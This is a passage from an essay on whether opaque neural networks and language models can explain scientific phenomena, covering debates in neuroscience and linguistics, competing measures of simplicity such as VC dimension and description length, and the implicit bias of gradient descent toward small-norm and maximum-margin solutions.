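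He adds that the method works only if the model accurately represents the connection between the altered input and the outcome, and only if the altered input doesn't stand in for some other cause that is missing from the data. In Deep Patient, for example, a long list of tests may reflect a doctor's suspicion that the patient is ill. Deleting the tests could change the prediction, but that would not show that tests make people ill. Researchers can rule out such mistakes only if they already know a lot about the phenomenon. Even then, they have found one relevant factor and not a full explanation. The climate model, for instance, contains no law or mechanism that leads from human activity to warmer air.

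Researchers who examine a network's internal calculations still need background knowledge. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on observations of the solar system, then searched for a formula that matched its internal calculations, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws.

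Scientists can therefore sometimes check the link from outside the network, if they know enough about the phenomenon to choose the right tests. Such a check falls short of what Räz and Beisbart want for full explanatory understanding, but it requires much less than knowing how the network computes its answers. Sullivan's appeal to saliency maps suggests that she needs about this much knowledge of the model. These maps are often unreliable, so experiments on the inputs may support her argument better.

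### Does better prediction cost understanding?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that models of neural systems can be intelligible or accurate, but not both. In 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published a fairly simple algorithm for estimating arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. Scientists can see how it works, although it rests on assumptions they know to be false. David Sussillo and colleagues later built a recurrent neural network for a similar task. It predicts accurately but is opaque. Chirimuuta thinks that writing out the network's equations would not help much, because they would have too many terms for anyone to understand intuitively what each one does.

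Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that accurate models may be harder to understand. They deny that such models must therefore give scientists less understanding of the brain. Their argument uses two imaginary scientists, Alice and Bob, who are trying to predict a quantity that depends on five factors. Suppose the true rule is

y = 0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅.

Bob's model adds the first two factors, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model has all five terms, but she always forgets the last one and sometimes mixes up the multipliers. If the factors are 10, 20, 30, 10 and 10, the right answer is 50. Bob gets 30. Alice gets 48 even if she swaps the first two multipliers. She understands the phenomenon better than Bob does, even though she understands her model less well than he understands his.

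The example illustrates the point about simplicity well, but it is a weaker answer to Beisbart, because Alice knows which real factor each term in her model stands for. The weights of a trained network have no such labels. Crook and Kästner recognise this obstacle. Training alone does not provide an explanation, so researchers have to extract one, and whether doing so deepens their understanding of the brain is an empirical question.

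Leo Kozachkov and colleagues learned something from recurrent networks without decoding every weight. They trained the networks to hold items in memory over a delay. Some of the networks had short-term synaptic plasticity, a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of connections and may support working memory in the brain. Networks with and without the mechanism coped well with distractions, but those with it deteriorated more gradually when they lost connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The result supports a hypothesis about the brain because the researchers knew what they had changed between the two sets of networks.

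Such similarities can be misleading. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, so a network may recognise the same objects as a person but do so differently. Crook and Kästner therefore want neuroscientists to combine networks with other models and biological experiments. Konstantin Willeke and colleagues, for example, created images that strongly excited individual neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. They found groups of neurons that preferred features such as eyes, fur or curves, much like certain units in an image classifier. They proposed using networks to predict how V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours, and testing those predictions in living animals.

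Marina Dubova and colleagues (2025) make a more general case for complex models in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* They treat simplicity as a proxy for other things scientists want from a model, such as accurate predictions, interpretability, guidance for further research and low cost, which a simpler model does not always provide better. They conclude that complex models are sometimes essential for scientific progress and that simple ones can complement them. Chirimuuta's worry could still apply to particular models, but this argument makes a general preference for simple ones hard to defend.

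### Language models as learners

Linguists disagree about whether language models can inform theories of human language. These networks learn mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Some linguists, including Roni Katzir, regard them as prediction tools that do not explain how people use or acquire language. Generative linguists, who follow Noam Chomsky, describe a language with explicit rules that build its sentences. A language model is far larger and harder to read than such a grammar.

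Millière uses the sentence "It's raining" to illustrate what explicit rules can offer. The word "it" refers to nothing, and generative linguists explain its presence with a principle that every clause must have a subject. A language model may produce the sentence correctly, but that does not explain why English needs the "it".

He nonetheless argues from link uncertainty that opacity is the wrong reason to dismiss language models. Linguists can strengthen the link by controlling what a model is trained on and comparing what it learns with what people learn. For instance, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained models on 100 million words of text after removing every example of a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days". The models still learned to handle it, probably by generalising from more common related constructions. This is a how-possibly explanation of learning a construction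 without ever encountering it.

Other experiments have had the opposite result. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first would give the ungrammatical "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained models on 9.6 million words of speech addressed to children and found that they did not learn the correct rule, but tended to rely on word order or particular words. Children may therefore need stronger built-in tendencies than these models had. In both experiments, researchers controlled the training data and so learned something about what learning a language requires. Millière thinks language models are most useful for questions of this kind, and that their relevance to adult grammar is more controversial.

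### Grammar as a real pattern

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, go further. They think the success of language models supports the reality of grammatical structure, though they do not want to replace linguistic theory. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. In an earlier version of the article, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) report that GPT-2, an early language model, always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one after a plural subject, and did so in 79% of cases after a singular subject. People produce the right form in such sentences about 85% of the time.

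The processes inside the network that produce this behaviour are probably messy, but Futrell and Mahowald argue that the concept of a grammatical subject is still the best way to make sense of the behaviour. They call grammar a "real pattern", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a description that leaves out most of the detail but still lets people predict what will happen and what would happen if things were different. Dennett imagined aliens who can predict from atomic physics that a certain clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop. If they didn't know that people have beliefs and desires, their theory would be accurate but absurdly cumbersome.

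Compression connects this idea to how language models learn. Futrell and Mahowald borrow an example from Stephen Wolfram, the fraction 3227/555, which equals 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating. Anyone who notices the pattern can work out that the millionth digit after the decimal point is 4 without calculating the digits before it. Similarly, a network that has learned how verbs agree with subjects can predict the verb in many sentences that weren't in its training data. Training favors compact representations of past text that help predict what comes next. Futrell and Mahowald write that "compressibility is structure" and argue that grammar, if it is real, is part of what makes this compression possible.

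This is a good reason to expect grammatical structure in a successful model, but the expectation can fail. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues describe a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical test sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. Of the 2024 state-of-the-art language models they tested, the best reached 57% accuracy, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words. The largest online corpus of Icelandic has about 2.6 billion words, and a search of it found no exceptions to the pattern. A model can evidently fail to learn a real pattern, even one that is perfectly regular in the available text.

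Danny Fox and Katzir object that people make mistakes in practice but have an underlying, error-free knowledge of grammar, called competence, whereas networks have only the error-prone practice. Futrell and Mahowald reply that networks allow a similar distinction, between the information in their internal representations and what a simple decoder extracts from them. They also point out that linguists infer human competence from what people say and how they judge sentences, and could infer a network's competence in the same way. This shows that networks might have competence, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given network does.

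### The 2026 exchange

The article appeared with 25 commentaries, several of which address the link between language models and people. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues, and separately Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, argue that language models learn many "impossible" languages, with rules unlike those of any human language, about as easily as real ones. If a model can fit almost anything, its success with English reveals little about English. Futrell and Mahowald compare this objection to the problem with Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers could use to reproduce any planetary path.

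Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested the idea by training models on English and on altered versions of it, including one that rearranged the words by a complicated fixed rule. The models learned real English most easily. Bolhuis and colleagues object that the models did worst on a version with randomly shuffled words, which has no structure and so is not a language. The differences for the other versions were small, and the critics think general complexity could explain them. They also cite studies in which models learned backwards English about as well as ordinary English.

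In their response to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) insist that every altered version was harder to learn than English. They add that a model can be informative without being limited to human languages, and that people may not be so limited either. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment to argue the opposite, because the impossible rules had a different effect on a brain network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language. People can evidently reach similar accuracy through different processes, so similar learning curves in people and models would not show that they learn in the same way.

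Philip Resnik raises this problem by imagining aliens who have learned to produce human language by reading everything ever written. He asks why anyone should expect the mechanisms in their brains to match ours. Sharks and dolphins both find prey, for example, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from sharks, including which of their assumptions about hunting were wrong. That seems right for how-possibly questions, but to explain how dolphins actually hunt, the scientists would also have to study dolphins.

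Futrell and Mahowald agree that linguists have relied too heavily on English and on closed models, and they call for research on more languages, on speech as well as text, and on training data closer to what children hear. They do not accept that these limits of present research are limits in principle. They also do not share the pessimism of Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who suggest that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Futrell and Mahowald argue that linguistics already has concepts that could make such explanations shorter.

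Futrell and Mahowald thus expect language models to become less opaque. The case for learning from these models does not depend on that, because most of the 2026 dispute concerns how closely they resemble human learners, and researchers can investigate much of this with controlled experiments. Opacity makes it harder to check how a model relates to its target, but an opaque model can still help explain that target. For example, Misra and Mahowald's experiment showed that a learner can pick up "a beautiful five days" from other constructions, although it did not make the models' weights any easier to interpret.

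## What counts as simple?

People who call a model simple may mean different things. For Futrell and Mahowald, who connect grammar with compression, a simple pattern has a short description. Chirimuuta wants equations with few enough terms for scientists to grasp, and Søgaard measures size by counting parameters. A claim that training favours simple solutions therefore means little until someone specifies the measure and what it applies to.

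| Measure | Formula or test | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | number of adjustable weights | a model class |
| Capacity (VC dimension) | largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way | a model class |
| Weight norm | √(w₁² + w₂² + …) | one setting of the weights |
| Description length | bits in the shortest description in a chosen language | any single object, such as a function or a file |
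| Smoothness, or low frequency | average squared slope, or the share of the function made up of slow waves | one function |
| Sensitivity | number of small input changes that alter the output | one function |
| Sparsity | number of nonzero entries | a list of weights, or a function written as a sum of terms |
| Rank | number of independent rows | a matrix of weights or activations |
| Ease of use | how often people can work out the output | a function as particular people see it |

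Two settings of the weights can have very different norms and still compute the same function. For example, a network that computes w₂ × w₁ × x outputs x when both weights are 1, and the norm of the weights is then √2, or about 1.4. It also outputs x when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, but the norm is then about 10. To get a property of the function, one can take the smallest norm among all the settings that compute it, which is √2 here.

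Sparsity and rank can also point in opposite directions. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is very sparse, with only 1,000 nonzero entries out of a million, yet it has the highest possible rank, 1,000. A matrix full of ones has no zeros at all, but its rank is 1 because every row repeats the first. (Activations are noisy, so measuring their rank takes more care.)

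Ease of use depends on presentation as well as on the function, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found with their two apartment-price models.

### Parity and a random table

The parity of ten bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. We can compare it with a function that has no pattern, made by flipping a coin to choose the output for each of the 1,024 possible inputs.

Parity has a very short description. The Python expression "sum(x) % 2" computes it in ten characters, or 80 bits. Almost no random table has a description much shorter than the table itself. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible 1,024-bit tables but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁴ programs shorter than 1,004 bits, so fewer than one table in a million has a description that short.

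Average sensitivity gives the opposite ranking. Changing any one bit of any input changes the parity, so parity has a sensitivity of 10 everywhere, the highest value possible. In the random table, two inputs that differ in one bit have different outputs about half the time, so the average sensitivity is near 5. *On the communication complexity of XOR functions* (2009) uses the more common definition, which takes the maximum over all inputs instead of the average. By that definition the two functions nearly tie, because about 11 of the 1,024 inputs in a random table will differ in output from at least nine of their ten neighbours.

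A decision tree for parity needs all 1,024 leaves because changing any one bit changes whether the number of ones is odd. Every sufficient reason for a parity output must therefore also include all ten bits. A tree for the random table can stop early wherever the remaining rows all have the same output. If it tests the bits in a fixed order, it needs about 735 leaves on average.

In Fourier analysis, too, parity is simple by one measure, sparsity, and complex by another, frequency. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, every function of ten bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, with up to 1,024 terms. Parity is a single term, the product of all ten bits, so it is as sparse as a function can be. But a product of more bits changes sign more often as the input changes, so parity is also the term with the highest frequency.

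| Measure | Parity | Random table | Simpler function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | about 80 bits in Python | about 1,024 bits | parity |
| Nonzero Fourier terms | 1 | about 1,000 | parity |
| Average sensitivity | 10 | about 5 | random table |
| Decision-tree leaves | 1,024 | about 735 | random table |

Some measures do roughly agree. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) separates measures that depend on a model of computation, such as circuit size, from intrinsic ones, such as sensitivity and the number of Fourier terms. Researchers often use the intrinsic measures to prove limits on the others. *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (2010) lists several measures that are polynomially related, meaning that none can exceed a fixed power of another. They include the depth of the best decision tree and the number of input bits needed to certify an output. Hao Huang proved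 in 2019 that maximum sensitivity belongs to this group. The agreement is loose, since a cubic bound, for example, allows one measure to be 1,000 when another is 10. Description length is not in the group, because parity on a million bits has a sensitivity of a million but can be written as a ten-character Python expression.

Nothing in the mathematics determines which ranking fits what a network finds easy to learn. That takes experiments, and networks often struggle with parity.

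### Simple classes and simple functions

Parity and the random table are individual functions, but the best-known theorems about simplicity and learning concern whole classes of functions. They use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines that divide a plane in two can shatter any three points that don't lie on one line, but they cannot shatter any four. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 3.

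In *Statistical learning theory and Occam’s razor* (2023), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg explains why this number matters. If the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

gap between training error and true error ≤ C × √((VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / number of examples),

where C is a constant. A smaller VC dimension gives a tighter guarantee, and a class with an infinite VC dimension has no guarantee of this kind. The guarantee covers only the gap. A class can be too simple to contain any good function, in which case training error and true error will both be high.

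A class with only one parameter can have an infinite VC dimension. The standard example has a parameter a and labels a number x positive if sin(ax) is above zero and negative if it is below. To make 0.1 negative, 0.01 positive and 0.001 negative, we start with 1, add 10 to make 0.1 negative, add 1,000 to make 0.001 negative, and multiply by π. With a = 1,011π, the three values of ax are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. The sine repeats every 2π, so these have the same sines as 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, which are negative, positive and negative. Adding 100 would have made 0.01 negative too. The same method works for 0.0001, 0.00001 and so on, with any labels, so the class shatters sets of every size and its VC dimension is infinite.

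The sine class can fit any labels because the digits of its parameter, a, store them. A real number can hold unlimited information, which a parameter count does not measure. If a computer stores a in 32 bits, the class has at most 2³² functions, so its VC dimension is at most 32. Vapnik read Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, as advice to use the fewest parameters. He suggested that statistics should perhaps discard the razor because the theory does not support that advice. Sterkenburg prefers to call the sine class complex, since it can fit anything, and to keep "simple" for classes of low capacity.

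In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measure a network's complexity by the number of separate pieces on which it computes a linear function. They describe a construction by Matus Telgarsky in which 3n + 4 neurons produce a sawtooth curve with 2ⁿ teeth, so 34 neurons are enough for 1,024 teeth. But this requires very particular weights, and slight random changes to them destroy most of the teeth. The number of pieces an architecture can produce may therefore be a poor guide to the number in a given network.

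A class can also have low capacity even if its members are complicated. For example, the 1,024 functions that each compute the parity of some subset of the ten bits have a VC dimension of 10. Linear classifiers on ten bits have a VC dimension of 11, so the parities are slightly simpler by this measure, even though the parity of all ten bits is as sensitive as a function can be.

A small set of rules can have members that are long to describe. Suppose we fill 100 truth tables on 20 bits by flipping coins, so that each takes about a million bits to describe. A table that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs has a probability of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of matching 1,000 random examples. The probability that any of the 100 tables is that inaccurate and still matches is at most about 0.4%. If a table matches all the examples, we can therefore be fairly confident that it is wrong on fewer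 than 1% of inputs. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes this argument for a set of mostly very long programs, whose length is irrelevant because "there still just aren't many of them".

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann used this observation to question what a well-known theorem shows about simplicity. In 1987, Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that an algorithm that picks sufficiently short hypotheses will learn well from a modest number of examples. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), Herrmann proved a very similar theorem that, read the same way, would be a reason to choose the most complex hypotheses instead. Both proofs depend on the algorithm considering few hypotheses.

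Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, object that there may be no most complex hypothesis to pick, since a hypothesis can have infinitely many encodings of ever greater length. They add that a small class is useful only if it contains the right function or a close approximation. Our 100 random tables almost certainly include neither, so none of them would match the examples. Someone who knows nothing about the target can start with short descriptions and allow longer ones until something fits, but can't start with the most complex ones because complexity has no natural upper limit. They regard this as a practical reason to search in order of simplicity, but agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not make simple hypotheses more likely to be true.

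### Description length depends on the language

The size of a function's description depends on what the language treats as basic. An ordinary decision tree tests one bit at a time, so it needs ten tests on every path, and 1,024 leaves, to find the parity of ten bits. If each test can find the parity of any group of bits, as in a variant that *On the communication complexity of XOR functions* discusses, the tree needs only one test and two leaves.

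Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, seems to avoid this problem because any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other. The invariance theorem makes this precise. For any two such languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. To prove it, write an interpreter in A that runs programs in B, and put it in front of the shortest B program for x. The combined program outputs x, and c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x.

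If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, switching languages adds little to the description of an incompressible one-megabyte file, which needs about eight million bits. But 10,000 bits is almost ten times the size of our random table, so for objects this small, the theorem allows the ranking to change with the language.

The parity table has a shorter Python program than a random table T, but another language can reverse that order. Suppose a language named Swap runs every Python program as usual, except that it prints T whenever Python would print the parity table, and the parity table whenever Python would print T. The short Python program for parity is then a short Swap program for T, while the shortest Swap program for parity is as long as the shortest Python program for T, around 1,000 bits. The invariance theorem still holds, because a Swap interpreter written in Python has to contain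 T, which makes the theorem's constant c at least as large as the difference between the two program lengths.

The mention of T in Swap's definition doesn't show that Swap is more artificial than Python. A Python interpreter written in Swap would also have to contain T, so a programmer who had only ever used Swap could make the same complaint about Python. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Someone whose basic colour words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention that date to define "green".

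Herrmann uses this point as a further argument against the 1987 theorem. A different encoding would give the algorithm an entirely different set of short hypotheses, so the theorem gives no reason to favour hypotheses that are simple in an objective sense. Sterkenburg concludes that capacity is the more robust notion. The VC dimension of a class depends only on which labels its members give to which inputs, not on how they are described.

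*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) extends the criticism to deep learning. Many researchers say that networks generalise because training picks simple functions, where "simple" means low norm, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity. Each is a property of an individual function or setting of the weights, so its value depends on a choice of parameters or description language. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this choice is itself an assumption about the problem, which the word "simple" tends to hide. Whether such an assumption can still explain generalisation is a separate dispute.

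### Is there a natural choice?

Scientists rarely work in anything like Swap. When they fit a curve to data, they usually consider a straight line simpler than a parabola. The line has fewer parameters, the class of lines has lower capacity than the class of quadratics, and most people find a line easier to use. Sterkenburg accepts that natural descriptions like this exist for many problems, and that their existence might explain why preferring simple hypotheses seems to work. He does not think it justifies the preference, because the theory does not guarantee that simple functions and low-capacity classes go together.

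Keinath-Esmail and Louis give a different answer, which is that a good measure of simplicity ought to depend on the representation, because learning does. Suppose an algorithm has to find a rule of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)" that agrees with its examples. Finding a rule with three such groups is NP-complete in general, which makes an efficient method unlikely. But one can rewrite any rule of this kind as a list of "or" conditions that must all hold. With two groups, for instance, "(A and B) or (C and D)" is equivalent to

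(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D).

An efficient method does exist for finding rules of this second kind. Although the rewritten rule is longer, a computer can learn the same function more easily when it is allowed to use that form.

They also observe that the data people care about usually have a lot of structure. Images and text compress well, and if one good compression program shrinks a file by 90%, at least some others will probably shrink it too. Measures may therefore agree on real data much more often than the worst cases suggest. This seems a fair reply to Swap, which someone has to design with a particular table in mind. Norm, smoothness and description length may still disagree about a trained network, but researchers can test whether they do.

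### Measuring trained networks with polynomials

A usable measure for modern networks has to work across architectures and be computable in reasonable time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, also wanted one that gradient descent could reduce during training. They gradually blend one real input, such as a photograph, into another, record the network's output at points along the way, and fit a polynomial to the results. A straight line is enough if the output changes steadily, but the fit needs higher-degree terms if the output swings back and forth.

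They build the polynomial from standard pieces called Chebyshev polynomials. With t running from −1 to 1 along the path, the first four are T₀ = 1, T₁ = t, T₂ = 2t² − 1 and T₃ = 4t³ − 3t. If c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on are the amounts of each piece in the fit, then

effective degree = 1 × |c₁| + 2 × |c₂| + 3 × |c₃| + …,

averaged over many pairs of inputs. Suppose the output is the probability that a picture shows a dog, and the path leads from a cat to a dog. An output of 0.5 + 0.4T₁ + 0.1T₃ rises steadily from 0 to 1 and has an effective degree of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. An output of 0.5 + 0.1T₁ + 0.4T₃ also starts at 0 and ends at 1, but on the way it climbs to 0.85 and falls back to 0.15. Its effective degree is 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3.

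Zhang and colleagues first tested the measure on networks trained to reproduce polynomials of known degree. For degrees 1, 2 and 5, they found effective degrees of 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92. Doubling the outputs roughly doubled these values, although it made the polynomials no more complicated. A normalised version of the measure, which divides by the sum of all the |c| values, barely changed.

They then trained an image classifier called ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, under 27 combinations of training settings. For each combination they compared several measures with the generalisation gap, here the accuracy on training data minus the accuracy on test data. Networks with a higher effective degree tended to have a larger gap, and this correlation was the strongest of any measure, including sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights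 change slightly. The weight norm had a negative correlation, so networks with larger weights tended to have smaller gaps. For these networks, two common measures of simplicity gave conflicting results about which ones were simple, even on natural photographs. The comparison slightly favours every measure except the norm, because the researchers reported the best-performing variant of effective degree and of each sharpness measure.

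The researchers also measured effective degree during a single training run, using a small network trained on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. Such networks often memorise their training examples first and get new ones right only much later, a delay known as grokking. Effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked near the point where the error on new examples dropped, and then fell, while the weight norm kept growing.

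Zhang and colleagues could add effective degree to the loss as a penalty, a form of explicit regularisation, because a computer can calculate the slope of its formula. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the test accuracy of a small vision transformer, another kind of image classifier, from 87.8% to 90.8%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it raised the accuracy of a bigger transformer from 71.4% to 72.8%, and from 74.4% to 75.0% with a better training recipe. It also improved results in four video games on levels the network had not seen. The gains on three language tasks were smaller, from 0.1 to 0.9 points, and none was larger than the typical variation between runs. The extra calculations can roughly double the training time.

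This measure also depends on the family of functions used to define it. Replacing Chebyshev polynomials with Legendre polynomials, another standard family, made little difference, with accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 90.2% and 89.9%. But Zhang and colleagues point out that waves or wavelets would give a different notion of simplicity. The choice of inputs matters more. When they applied the penalty along paths between images of random noise instead of real photographs, the gain disappeared and accuracy was 87.3%. The gain came from simplicity near the data, and a network that is simple there may be very irregular elsewhere.

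In one test, a penalty on complexity had no effect on what the network relied on. Each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to give the right answer. The network was more than 99.8% accurate with or without the penalty. Scrambling the digits cut its accuracy to about 48%, roughly chance, while scrambling the photographs did not change it. The network had learned to use the digits, which are the simpler feature, so penalizing complexity did not push it toward using the vehicles.

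## Why does gradient descent favour some simple solutions?

In the test by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the digits and the vehicles were each enough to fit the training data, but the trained network relied on the digits. Overparameterised networks can often fit the same data in more than one way. The loss is zero for every exact fit, so which one training reaches must depend on something else, such as where the weights start, how the computer updates them, or how the function depends on them. For a few simple models, mathematicians can work out exactly which fit training reaches.

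### The fit with the smallest weights

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and the right answer 5. It fits the example whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has infinitely many solutions, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). With the squared error as the loss, the slope is 2 × (output − 5) for w₁ and twice that for w₂, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), however large the error is. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.05, the weights move to (0.5, 1) and then to (0.75, 1.5), and each further step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2).

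Of all the exact fits, (1, 2) has the smallest Euclidean norm, √5 or about 2.24. Every other exact fit is (1, 2) plus some multiple k of (2, −1), which leaves the output unchanged. Since (2, −1) is at right angles to (1, 2), Pythagoras's theorem gives a squared norm of 5 + 5k², which is smallest when k is zero.

The same argument works for any number of weights and examples. Each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain such a sum. Mathematicians say that they stay in the span of the data. Let w be the fit that training reaches and v any other exact fit. The two give the same output on every training input, so v − w is at right angles to all of those inputs, and therefore to w. Hence

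|v|² = |w|² + |v − w|²,

and v has the larger norm.

Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, prove a more general version for gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Training a linear model on the squared error leads to the exact fit nearest to the starting weights, whatever they are. For example, if the two weights start at (2, −1), they end at (3, 1), because no update can remove the part of the starting weights at right angles to the data. When training starts at zero, the solution has a small norm without any norm penalty in the loss, because the weights move only in directions set by the data.

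### The same equation with squared weights

Now suppose that w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and that gradient descent adjusts u₁ and u₂ instead. The model can still compute every function with non-negative weights, so (1, 2) is still available. If u₁ and u₂ each start at one thousandth, w₁ and w₂ each start at one millionth. With small steps, training then ends with (w₁, w₂) at about (0.0016, 2.499), so the first input has almost no effect on the model's output.

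The loss is now (u₁² + 2u₂² − 5)². Near the start the output is almost zero, so the slopes are about −20u₁ and −40u₂. Each slope is proportional to its weight, so growth compounds. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step raises u₁ by about 2% and u₂ by about 4%. These rates fall as the error shrinks, but the second remains twice the first because the second input is twice as large. When w₂ has grown 2.5 million-fold, w₁ has grown by only about the square root of that, 1,580-fold. By then the output has reached 5, so the error is zero and both weights stop growing.

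Two non-negative fits use only one input, (5, 0) and (0, 2.5), and training approaches the one with the smaller total, (0, 2.5). This total, w₁ + w₂, equals u₁² + u₂², the squared norm of the numbers that gradient descent adjusts. It is 3 for (1, 2) and 2.5 for (0, 2.5), but (1, 2) has the smaller norm when measured in w₁ and w₂. So both runs end at or near the smallest weights, but what counts as small depends on how the model is written. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly argued that a choice of parameters is itself an assumption about the problem.

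A small total does not always mean a sparse fit. If both inputs were 1, the equation would be w₁ + w₂ = 5, the weights would grow at the same rate and training would end at (2.5, 2.5). The starting size also matters a great deal:

| Starting value of w₁ and w₂ | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.016 | 2.492 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016 | 2.499 |

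From a start of 1, the result is close to (1.4, 1.8), where plain gradient descent would end from the same place. One weight can't outgrow the other by much.

Chou and colleagues present a theorem that covers any number of weights, when each weight is a product of several factors that start at the same small value α. Let d be the number of weights and Q the smallest total that any non-negative exact fit can have. With two factors per weight, the final total exceeds Q by at most the fraction

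log(d) / log(Q / (dα²)).

In our example, this guarantees a total within 4.9% of the minimum, and the actual excess is about 0.03%. The guarantee is much weaker for large models. With a million weights and the same Q, the factors would have to start near 10⁻⁶³ to guarantee a total within 5%. If each weight is instead a product of three factors, starting them at 0.0004 is enough. Extra layers can therefore strengthen the bias considerably without letting the model represent any new functions.

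Training takes longer to get going when the initial weights are very small, because the gradients there are almost zero. The theorem applies only to gradient flow in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own separate chain of weights. Practical networks mix their inputs and have nonlinear activation functions.

### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers need a separate analysis because their usual losses never reach zero. In a two-class problem, let m be the model's output on an example multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so that m is positive when the model is right. The logistic loss for that example is log(1 + e^(−m)). Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its weights doubles every m and lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow for as long as training continues. The class the model chooses depends on the direction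 in which they grow, not on their overall size.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Suppose m is 5 for one example and 10 for another. The loss falls exponentially with m, so the first example has about 150 times as much influence on the next update. Doubling the weights raises the values to 10 and 20, and the ratio to about 22,000. The examples nearest the boundary soon determine almost every update, and the boundary settles where their influences balance.

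The maximum-margin direction is also the direction of the smallest weights for which m is at least 1 on every example, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the maximum margin's role in classification to the minimum norm's role in regression. However, the starting weights affect the outcome only in regression, because in classification the weights grow without limit and the start becomes negligible.

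The direction of the weights converges very slowly. Over t steps, the loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, but the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap. This may be why it can help to continue training when the loss is already tiny.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Between the 400th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer rose from 20.3 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, probably because larger weights make a network more confident in its remaining mistakes. The theorem does not cover this network, but the measurements agree with it. The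 steady growth of the weights might also explain why Zhang, Li and colleagues saw the norm rise in a network whose function was becoming simpler.

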